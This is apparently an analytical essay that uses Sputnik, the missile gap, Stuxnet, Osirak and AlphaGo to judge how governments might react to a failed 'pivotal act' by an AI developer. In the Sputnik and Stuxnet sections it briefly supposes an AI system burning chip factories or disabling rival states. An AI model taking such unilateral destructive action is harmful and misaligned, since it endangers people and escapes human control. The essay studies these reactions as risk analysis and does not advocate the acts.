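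The launch proved that a Soviet rocket could put a substantial weight into orbit. Reaching orbit takes more speed than sending the same weight to another continent, so the rocket could presumably also reach the United States. The Soviet news agency had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August, and the same type of rocket carried Sputnik. The launch did not show whether a warhead would survive its fall back through the atmosphere, how accurately it would land, or how many such missiles the Soviet Union had, a number Americans argued about for the next four years.

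### What officials knew and what the public concluded

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) explains that American officials had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told President Eisenhower's senior advisers on 10 October that the launch was not a surprise. In November 1956, intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite any time after November 1957. Dulles had an interest in saying that he had seen it coming, but the estimate was made before the launch, and the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) record no challenge to it.

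Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told the same meeting that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was more advanced than his department had believed. But he did not think the Soviet lead in satellites proved a lead in missiles. The Soviet Union had used a military rocket and had set out to be first. The American satellite programme, Project Vanguard, used separate rockets so that it would not delay missile development, and the government had never made being first a major objective.

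Quarles also saw an advantage in the launch. The United States wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union and worried that other countries would object to satellites crossing their territory. Sputnik crossed almost every country and nobody protested. On 8 October Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", according to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, and Eisenhower asked about an American reconnaissance satellite.

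Eisenhower tried to calm the public. On 9 October he said that the satellite had not increased his concern about national security "by one iota", in the words of The Harvard Crimson's *Satellite Maintains Steady Course* (1957). At a meeting the next day, he told his advisers to say that the United States had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing the whole scientific community into a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, hesitantly asked whether the country should plan to get a person into orbit or reach the Moon first. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field.

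Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, compares the public's shock to Pearl Harbor and says the launch created "an illusion of a technological gap". Many Americans took Sputnik as confirmation that the Soviet Union had working intercontinental missiles. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said Americans now knew "beyond a doubt" that the Russians had the ultimate weapon. On 3 November a second Sputnik carried a dog and about 500 kilograms into orbit, while the first planned American Vanguard satellite weighed about a kilogram and a half. Eisenhower's reassurances made many people think he did not understand what had happened.

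Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. He seems to have been sincerely alarmed, but he also saw an issue that could help his party and his career. His hearings opened on 25 November, included 73 witnesses and kept the subject in the news for weeks. Officials who had not been surprised by Sputnik therefore had to respond to the surprise of Congress and the electorate.

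### Which responses predated the launch?

Eisenhower had already begun to change his plan when he told his advisers to defend it. On 8 October he had asked the defence secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket that could launch a satellite, but the order did not reach the Army's rocket centre in Alabama until 8 November. The government had earlier rejected the Army's satellite proposal in favour of Vanguard, and Sputnik revived it.

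**The Gaither Report.** The National Security Council authorized this secret study on 4 April 1957, before Sputnik, as part of a review of civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Many readers took it as a response to Sputnik because it reached Eisenhower on 7 November. H. Rowan Gaither first led the group of outside experts, formally the Security Resources Panel (1957). They went well beyond their original question about shelters and warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. They recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and the number of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240.

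The panel put the cost of its most urgent measures, mainly for missiles and bombers, at $19 billion over five years. Air defences, fallout shelters and other protection for civilians would cost another $25 billion. Together they would add nearly $9 billion a year to a defence budget of $38 billion, an increase of almost a quarter. Eisenhower did not adopt the whole programme, but in January 1958 he approved further studies on defences, nuclear forces and shelters. The panel was set up before Sputnik, but the launch made its audience much more receptive to its warnings.

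**The Vanguard failure.** On 6 December 1957 a Vanguard rocket carrying a small test satellite rose about a yard from its launch pad in Florida, fell back and exploded. The test was not a reaction to Sputnik. John Hagen, who ran the project, had told the October meeting that the vehicle was already on its way to Florida for a December test. But after Sputnik the White House invited the press to watch, hoping to restore confidence, and a failure that engineers might otherwise have treated as an ordinary setback became a national humiliation. The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than three months after receiving its order. A second Vanguard exploded in February.

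The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to manage ambitious military research, including, at first, space projects. None of the advisers who met on 10 October 1957 mentioned such an agency. The Gaither panel complained that rivalry between the armed services made new weapons hard to manage, and it wanted research on the main systems concentrated in fewer hands. That complaint probably predated Sputnik, but the agency was created after the launch.

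Eisenhower first spoke publicly of a civilian space agency on 13 November 1957, and the explosion of the Vanguard rocket in December added to the pressure for one. Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act the following July, and Eisenhower signed it on 29 July 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October with 8,240 staff and about $340 million, by its own account. Some 8,000 of the staff came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had done aviation research since 1915 and had already begun to work on space. NASA was therefore largely an existing agency that was given more money and a wider mission in response to Sputnik.

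Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958 to support education that it considered important to defence, especially in science. Eisenhower had announced on 7 November 1957 that he wanted better science and technology teaching. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes both this law and the Space Act to the competition that Sputnik exposed. The education law is the clearest example of a response to Sputnik that had little to do with rockets.

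The United States was already building long-range missiles before Sputnik. Eisenhower dated its all-out effort from a 1955 report by James Killian's advisory committee. In late November 1957 Quarles told Johnson's hearings that the government had not sped up any rocket programme since the launch and did not need to. But the Sputniks and the Soviet missile test later led the government to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapon programmes at the same time, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA.

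### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper that June presented his claim as fact.

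The agencies became somewhat more sceptical in August 1959, when a panel of outside experts looked at the record of Soviet test launches. The panel had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, but the Soviet Union had carried out only 25. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The agencies stopped calling it a crash programme, but they still expected hundreds of missiles within a few years. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that the CIA kept secret for decades, compare the forecasts issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later found the Soviet Union had deployed:

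| Date | Launchers actually deployed | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies were badly wrong even about the summer of 1960, only a few months ahead. The main reason was that American analysts expected the Soviet army to deploy the rocket that had launched Sputnik in large numbers. This was a reasonable guess, because Soviet engineers kept testing the rocket, but it was too unwieldy for wide use. It needed enormous support facilities and burned a very cold fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. The Soviet government deployed only a few and waited for better missiles, a decision the analysts did not know about.

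Interests also shaped the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, usually gave the highest, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Senators who wanted more defence spending, among them Johnson and John F. Kennedy, argued the Air Force's case. In August 1960 the three main forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700 missiles, and the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate.

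Analysts had evidence against a large Soviet missile force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, estimated that building 500 operational missiles on the expected timetable might take as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody found signs of work on that scale. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The flights ended after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

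In August 1960 an American satellite in a secret programme called CORONA returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union, with more usable coverage than all 24 U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. Better photographs that summer let analysts check the suspected sites, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had done much to spread the idea of the gap, published the estimate's main finding.

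By then the United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959, when it deployed its first ICBM unit. The new estimate helped officials to make sounder defence purchases in 1962 and 1963, but they had spent almost four years planning against a force that did not exist. Sputnik had also helped to expose the error, because the lack of protest over its flights strengthened the case for sending satellites over other countries. Eisenhower approved one such programme, CORONA, in February 1958.

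### Why one visible feat misled so many people

Observers took Sputnik as evidence that the Soviet Union had a working missile, then that it had hundreds, and they judged Soviet science and schools in general by its rockets. The first inference was fairly sound. The evidence for each later inference was weaker, but the public was not correspondingly less confident in it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the second error easier to see. Call the launch *S*, and compare the forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 launchers in 1961 with the forecast that it would have four. The rule is:

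P(200 | *S*) / P(4 | *S*) = [P(*S* | 200) / P(*S* | 4)] × [P(200) / P(4)]

The left side gives the odds after the launch, and the last fraction gives the odds before it. The fraction in square brackets compares how likely the launch was under each forecast. A country on its way to four launchers could put up a satellite almost as easily as a country on its way to 200, so that fraction is close to one, and the launch should barely have changed anyone's view about which forecast was right. But it was strong evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union could not build a long-range rocket at all. Officials had already given up that idea, which is probably why the launch surprised them less than it surprised the public.

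Analysts' failure to find more construction work was much better evidence than Sputnik of how many launchers the Soviet Union had, because 200 launchers would probably have left more traces than four. But few people outside the intelligence agencies knew about this evidence, while Sputnik was widely known. Soviet secrecy made the imbalance worse. The government publicized its successes and hid nearly everything else, so outsiders could not weigh a spectacular result against the usual delays and accidents.

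A Vanguard rocket exploded in public, and widely reported failures like this convinced many people that American missiles were in trouble too, although several were developing well. Observers judged each country's whole military programme by its satellite launches, so they overestimated the Soviet Union and underestimated the United States, which made the gap look wider than it was.

### New agencies and private contractors

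ARPA and NASA gave the government more control over research, but the companies that built rockets remained private. Convair built the Atlas missile, and the Martin Company built the Titan missile and the Vanguard rocket. CIA analysts asked American contractors what a large missile deployment would look like. The Gaither panel included executives from companies such as Bell Telephone Laboratories.

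Some members of Congress wanted an arrangement closer to the nuclear model, with space under the Atomic Energy Commission. S. Paul Johnston, who took part in the White House panel on the question, called this "the least practical" option because the commission had no experience with space and already had a demanding job. Killian suggested a central military space laboratory modeled on Los Alamos as one possibility. He also reported that many scientists strongly opposed military control, and Eisenhower chose the civilian aviation body.

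NASA took projects mostly from other parts of the government. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Killian and Eisenhower discussed moving the Army's missile agency, including the team behind Explorer 1, into NASA, and Eisenhower expected the Army to object. The contrast with atomic energy probably arose because the government had started the atomic industry itself during a war, whereas aircraft companies already existed in 1957 and were used to working for the armed services. Contracts gave Washington considerable influence over these companies, as in soft nationalization, but the companies already depended on them before Sputnik.

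### What Sputnik can show about a failed operation

Sputnik easily passes the first two of the five tests. Policymakers knew about it within hours, and the Soviet government claimed it. On the third test, estimates of Soviet power rose a little inside the Eisenhower administration and much more outside it. The larger rise mattered more in this case because voters and members of Congress could force a response from officials who thought little had changed.

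Nearly everyone who wanted a response to Sputnik wanted more technology, and commentators usually have the same response in mind when they call an AI result a "Sputnik moment". Bronk and Eisenhower argued for keeping to the existing plan, but they did not argue that satellites were dangerous. Because the satellite was harmless, people had little reason to demand a ban.

It is harder to tell whether Sputnik made governments do anything they would not have done anyway. *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) argues that historians have been wrong to judge Eisenhower's space policy simply as a response to Sputnik. That fits Vanguard and the interest in reconnaissance satellites, which both predated Sputnik, but it fits NASA less well. In February 1958 Eisenhower was still saying that he would rather have a good missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".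 That same month he asked his science advisers to design a new space organization, which Launius describes as giving in. Without Sputnik the United States would still have had missiles and satellites, but it probably would not have had NASA in 1958, and it would have had less reason to hurry.

The Sputnik case supports part of the worry about a failed pivotal act, because it shows that a demonstration can start a race even if it hurts nobody and experts saw it coming. The case also suggests that governments might badly overestimate an AI system after seeing one impressive part of an operation, particularly if its developer kept the rest secret. If a company burned several chip factories before police stopped it, the attack would prove that its system could reach those factories. Outsiders might then assume that the system could disable an army, although the attack would be weak evidence for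 that.

Sputnik was a success that a rival government wanted everyone to admire, so it is weak evidence of how states would treat a developer that had attacked them. Americans could not arrest anyone for Sputnik or seize the organization responsible, and they had no damage to repair, so their choice was mostly between competing harder and staying calm.

The Vanguard explosion is a closer match in one respect, because it was a failure that the world watched. Americans responded by trying harder, but the rocket was theirs and they wanted it to work. The explosion also led people to underrate other American rockets that were making good progress. A clumsy AI operation could similarly reassure governments, even if a more capable system were nearly ready.

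## Stuxnet, a covert operation exposed in 2010

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It became public in the summer of 2010, after spreading to computers far from the plant. Of the historical cases, it comes closest in form to a failed pivotal act. Two governments secretly tried to hold back a rival's programme by technical means, outsiders exposed the operation, and the programme survived. But the planners were attempting much less than a pivotal act, since they targeted one country and hoped mainly to delay its programme.

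### The secret operation and its discovery

Enrichment plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to make uranium usable as reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, in a bomb. The American government feared that Iran was working towards a bomb. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes the choice that President George W. Bush reportedly faced. Israel was pressing for an air strike on the Natanz enrichment plant, but another war looked politically impossible after the invasion of Iraq. Talks might fail while Iran went on enriching uranium. Bush asked for a third option, and the military's Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation. The Americans and Israelis began Operation Olympic Games in 2007.

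Stuxnet probably reached Iran in 2009. It made centrifuges break while hiding the cause from the operators, and the plant's managers blamed human error. As long as they believed that, Iran's government did not know there was an attack to respond to.

On 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who worked for an antivirus company in Belarus, came across Stuxnet while going through his e-mail, according to Zetter (2011). An archived Wikipedia article attributes its escape to a programming error in an update. Stuxnet infected an engineer's computer at Natanz and spread when he connected the machine to the internet at home. By the end of September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly three-fifths of them in Iran. Few of their owners suffered any damage, because the attackers had tailored the destructive part to Natanz.

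### How far it set Iran back

The best evidence of the damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly counted the machines at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses their reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. Up to ten per cent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, so Stuxnet seems to have caused about a year's normal breakage in a few months. Faulty parts could also have caused the failures, but they would not explain why the machines had taken so long to break.

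The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose while its centrifuges were breaking. Iran soon replaced the lost machines with hundreds of new ones, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a newspaper report. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*.

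Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. American officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018), a Carnegie Endowment report, put the delay at more than a year. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), a summary of her argument in Physics Today, explains that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran could then repair.

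Some of these estimates measure different things. A stockpile can grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without sabotage, and Albright and colleagues noted that output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. But the officials who gave the longest estimates had an interest in defending the operation, and nobody outside Iran knows how fast the plant would otherwise have expanded. The inspectors' figures are more consistent with a delay of months than with one of two years.

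### Iran's cyber institutions and attacks

In March 2012 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, announced a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to defend the country's networks and find new ways to attack its enemies' networks. Its members included the heads of the intelligence and security services and of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from the regular army. The council had its own budget and could make law. *Iran's Emergence as a Cyber Power*, a paper from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, treats Stuxnet as the push Iran needed to formalize and expand its cyber forces.

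Attacks that researchers and Western officials attribute to Iran followed within months. In August 2012 malware called Shamoon destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. From September, attackers disrupted the online services of American banks by flooding them with traffic. Later, Iranian hackers caused heavy losses at the Sands casino company after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, urged the United States to bomb Iran instead of negotiating. Iran's government has denied responsibility.

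Most of these attacks had a more immediate trigger than whatever Iran learned from Stuxnet about cyber weapons. In April 2012 someone wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, and four months later Shamoon did much the same to Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Some analysts explain the bank attacks as a reply to American sanctions, others as a reply to Stuxnet. The attack on Sheldon Adelson's casino company came after he publicly suggested that the United States detonate a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning.

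Iran's hacking also began before Stuxnet was found. Anderson and Sadjadpour date its first organized campaigns to 2007, three years earlier. Most of the victims were Iranians at home or abroad whom the government regarded as enemies. In December 2009, after mass protests over a disputed election, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army took Twitter offline for several hours. In September 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch security company DigiNotar, which allowed the government to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Iran therefore already had hackers and a reason to pay for them, and after Stuxnet they began to attack foreign companies on a large scale as well.

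Iran's disruptive attacks became less frequent after it signed a nuclear agreement with six powers in 2015, although its espionage continued. This looks more like retaliation than a race for a decisive weapon, since a government that thought cyber weapons were decisive would have had little reason to reduce its attacks because of a nuclear agreement.

Some writers credit Stuxnet with bringing Iran to the negotiating table by showing how far the United States and Israel would go. The timing does little to support this. Iran kept adding to its stockpile of enriched uranium for three years after the exposure, and serious talks began only after Hassan Rouhani won the 2013 presidential election on a promise to improve the economy by settling the nuclear dispute.

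### Military cyber units outside Iran

Other governments enlarged their military cyber units in the 2010s. The Netherlands set up a cyber command in 2014 and Germany in 2017. In 2016 the NATO countries declared cyberspace a domain of military operations alongside land, sea and air.

US Cyber Command, the largest of the new commands, cannot have been a response to Stuxnet's exposure. The American defence secretary ordered its creation in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010, a month before Ulasen found the software. American officials may have learned something from running the Olympic Games operation, but they did not need its public exposure to do so.

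Armed forces had been interested in cyber attacks long before Stuxnet was exposed. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, dates military cyber attacks to the 1990s. Between 1996 and 1998, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia stole thousands of documents from American government and military institutions. In 2007 attackers knocked out Estonian government and bank websites during a dispute with Russia, and Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. NATO countries opened a cyber defence centre in the Estonian capital the next year. In 2009 Mike McConnell, who had recently stepped down as head of American intelligence, published an article titled "Cyberwar is the New Atomic Age".

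Aanonsen nevertheless calls Stuxnet a paradigm shift. She points to a surge of spending on cyber defence and cyber weapons, and to a burst of academic writing on cyber war that faded after 2016, when Russian interference in the American election turned attention to propaganda. Dunn Cavelty (2017) argues instead that the image of the cyber threat had been stable since the late 1990s and that Stuxnet did not substantially change it. The best-known phrase of the Stuxnet period, a "digital Pearl Harbor", dates from 1991. Both scholars may be partly right, because Aanonsen is describing how much people talked about cyber war and Dunn Cavelty is describing what they feared from it.

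Stuxnet probably did most to change the protection of factories, power stations and water systems. According to Aanonsen, engineers before 2010 commonly assumed that attackers had no interest in industrial control systems, so they gave these systems little protection.

### Did it show the power of cyber weapons or their limits?

Lindsay and Kello drew opposite conclusions from Stuxnet in *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who had written a detailed study of the operation, thought it showed how hard such attacks are. The Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the intelligence agencies' existing staff and experience. The Iranians had made the attack easier by leaving default passwords unchanged and failing to fix known flaws. Even so, the attackers needed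 years of preparation, and they avoided causing a catastrophic breakdown at the plant, apparently because they feared discovery. Once the attack was discovered, security specialists around the world gave Iran free advice and repairs.

Lindsay also argued that cyber weapons are of little use for making threats, because an attacker who describes the weapon in advance tells the target what to fix. In his original study, he had concluded that such weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, contrary to the common fear that they help the weak.

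Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, answered that the harm was growing with each case, from Estonia's websites to Iran's centrifuges to Saudi Aramco's computers. He suggested that states might have avoided worse attacks because they feared retaliation, just as they avoid using nuclear weapons. He accepted that a new weapon does not determine strategy, but he thought it creates pressure to act before anyone has worked out what it is good for. This last point is close to the worry about a failed pivotal act, since governments can start racing for a technology without understanding it accurately.

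The evidence from Stuxnet favors Lindsay's case. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, weighed the operation's costs against its benefits and found that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment. Serious physical damage from cyber attacks has also remained rare. Kello's comparison with nuclear weapons is strained, because governments held back from nuclear war after seeing two destroyed cities, and nobody had seen a comparable cyber attack. But Lindsay's argument depends heavily on how much skilled human work the operation took, so it would be weaker for an AI system that could do that work itself.

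### Osirak, and the difference between learning and being attacked

Iran had two reasons to build up after Stuxnet. It had seen that software could wreck machinery, and it had been attacked. Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq helps to separate these reasons, because it gave Iraq only the second.

In June 1981 Israeli F-16 aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Iraq described it as a research reactor, but the Israeli government was convinced that it served a secret weapons project. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, using enriched uranium. The programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

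Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq never got a bomb, and that the harder route may have delayed the programme too long for it to succeed before the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. But the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, and illegal production would probably have led the supplier to cut off the fuel, so the raid may have removed only a small danger. Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, gave Saddam Hussein another reason to want a bomb, so the raid was probably not the only cause of the programme. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence nonetheless makes it hard to treat the raid as a minor cause.

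The raid taught Iraqi officials that Israel was willing to attack them and that a large reactor in plain view made an easy target. It taught them almost nothing about technology, since they already knew that bombs could destroy a building. Had they been reacting to a demonstration of technology, they would have wanted the F-16s Israel used, but they chose to make nuclear weapons in secret.

The cases so far combine learning and being attacked in different ways:

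| Government responding | Had it been attacked? | What it learned about the technology | What it expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union after Hiroshima | No | How destructive the atomic bomb was | Its atomic bomb project |
| United States after Sputnik | No | Little inside the government, much outside it | Space, missile and education programmes |
| Iraq after Osirak | Yes | Almost nothing | A secret nuclear weapons programme |
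| Iran after Stuxnet | Yes | That software could wreck its centrifuges | Enrichment, cyber defence and cyber attack |
| Other governments after Stuxnet | No | That software could wreck centrifuges | Cyber units that were already growing |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because they come from the same event. Iran and the rest of the world saw the same demonstration, but the clearest changes came in Iran. This suggests that being attacked mattered more than learning what cyber weapons could do, though the comparison is rough because Iran was also under heavy sanctions and suffered further cyber attacks in 2012. Hiroshima and Sputnik show that a demonstration can lead a state to join a race even if it was not attacked, but both displayed something much more impressive than the loss of a tenth of the centrifuges at one plant.

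An attacked government may therefore build up even after a clumsy or mostly unsuccessful operation. If a failed pivotal act made AI look weak, the targeted states would still know someone had tried to disable them. They might respond with something other than AI, as Iraq did, or keep the same programme and hide it better. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on preventive strikes, warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Hidden AI programmes would be harder for rivals to watch and safety inspectors to reach.

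### What officials saw, believed and did

For about a year, Iran's managers noticed broken centrifuges and IAEA inspectors counted them, but nobody outside the operation knew of an attack. The answer to the first of the five questions changed only when the Stuxnet software escaped, so the demonstration came more from that mistake than from the sabotage.

Officials then traced the damage to software fairly quickly. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites and claimed his staff had caught it in time. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran's leaders had been blaming the West for a year and a half when the New York Times published a detailed account of American and Israeli responsibility in June 2012.

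Stuxnet raised public estimates of cyber weapons' power more than expert estimates. In January 2011 the Russian government said that the software could have caused a new Chernobyl, and in 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of an attack comparable to 11 September. Specialists had less to learn because, as Segal notes in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, researchers had long predicted that code could damage machinery and had shown it in controlled tests. Some specialists, including Lindsay, came away less impressed with cyber weapons than before.

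Governments mostly concluded that they needed more cyber capability, for defence and for attack. They also made some attempts at restraint. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The rule was voluntary, and that December hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine for several hours.

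It is harder to show that Stuxnet made governments do things they would not have done anyway. Outside Iran, it probably brought more money and attention to existing plans. Iran would have had hackers anyway, but it might not have set up the 2012 council so soon or turned so readily against foreign companies. Its enrichment programme grew both before and after the attack. The operation did not satisfy the attackers for long. Sabotage attributed to Israel destroyed centrifuges at Natanz in 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

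## AlphaGo and DeepSeek as Sputnik moments

Commentators have compared both AlphaGo's victories and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, and two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply.

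AlphaGo and DeepSeek are closer to a failed pivotal act than Hiroshima or Sputnik are in one respect, because the technology is AI. But people who call something a "Sputnik moment" may be asking for money, reporting that officials have changed their minds, or claiming that spending has gone up, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Who compared AlphaGo with Sputnik

AlphaGo searched through possible moves using two neural networks, one to propose promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. It improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one and Ke Jie three to nil. Neither match showed that AI could do anything outside Go, but people in China have played Go for thousands of years and regard it as a test of intelligence.

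Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, made the best-known version of the comparison in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He treats the Ke Jie match as the event that set off Beijing's rush into AI. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, instead identifies the 2016 Lee Sedol match as China's Sputnik moment. The matches were fourteen months apart, and which one is chosen matters a great deal for deciding what caused the plan.

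Both accounts also served a purpose beyond describing history. Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture capital fund, so he gained if people believed that Chinese AI was taking off. The Council on Foreign Relations article argued that China would probably dominate AI unless American policy changed massively, and it called for a surge of funding like the one after Sputnik. These motives don't make the comparison false, but they do make the number of people repeating it poor evidence that it is true.

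### When China began to draft its plan

China already had an AI policy before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2015 the State Council, the central government's cabinet, issued guidelines called "Internet+" on applying digital technology across the economy. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after the match, but according to its opening line, officials wrote it to carry out the 2015 guidelines (CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* is an English translation).

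Work on the larger plan had begun by 1 September 2016, when an expert committee met under the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to a Fudan University notice, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The science ministry had commissioned the academy to write a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The experts intended to cover AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and unmanned systems. Versions of all five subjects appear in the plan the government released in July 2017.

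The Ke Jie match cannot have started the drafting, which was at least eight months old by then. AI had also entered the national innovation strategy for 2030 earlier in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, written around the time of the match. The match may have helped sell the plan to the public or sped up its final approval, but officials could hardly have written a document of that scope in the six weeks between the match and 8 July, when the government completed the text.

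The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible cause. The expert committee met less than six months after it, and Chinese engineers then arguing for a national programme mentioned AlphaGo. But they also mentioned smart cities, manufacturing and the spread of sensors and data, which had interested them for years. The Fudan notice does not include the ministry's reasons for wanting a strategy.

### What the match changed, and what the plan promised

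The clearest sign that AlphaGo changed officials' beliefs comes from the Chinese military, which normally looks for lessons in other countries' wars. According to an article in Lawfare, the Lee Sedol match appears to have caught the imagination of the military's most senior officers, who held seminars on what it meant. They were drawing large conclusions from a board game. War involves hidden information, unreliable communications and no agreed rules, and AlphaGo had dealt with none of these. But as Sputnik had shown, a demonstration can change plans without being good evidence.

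The plan itself says less about AlphaGo than the popular story would suggest. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that its opening account of China's strategic situation does not mention the matches. It says that developed countries are adopting AI strategies to improve their competitiveness and security, that China still lags in basic theory and advanced chips, and that an ageing population and a slower economy make AI useful at home. It then sets targets for three dates:

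| Date | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

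The money columns show officials' targets for the size of the industry, not public spending. Reaching those targets would require the core industry to grow by about a fifth a year between 2020 and 2030. That is fast, but it is steady growth planned over a decade, quite different from Stalin's open-ended order of August 1945.

MIT Technology Review reported that the government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in the AI industry by 2018. The three-year plan of May 2016 had set a target of creating an AI market of about that size, on the order of 100 billion yuan, by the same year. If the magazine's figure came from that plan, it was a target for the size of the market, not a pledge of government money.

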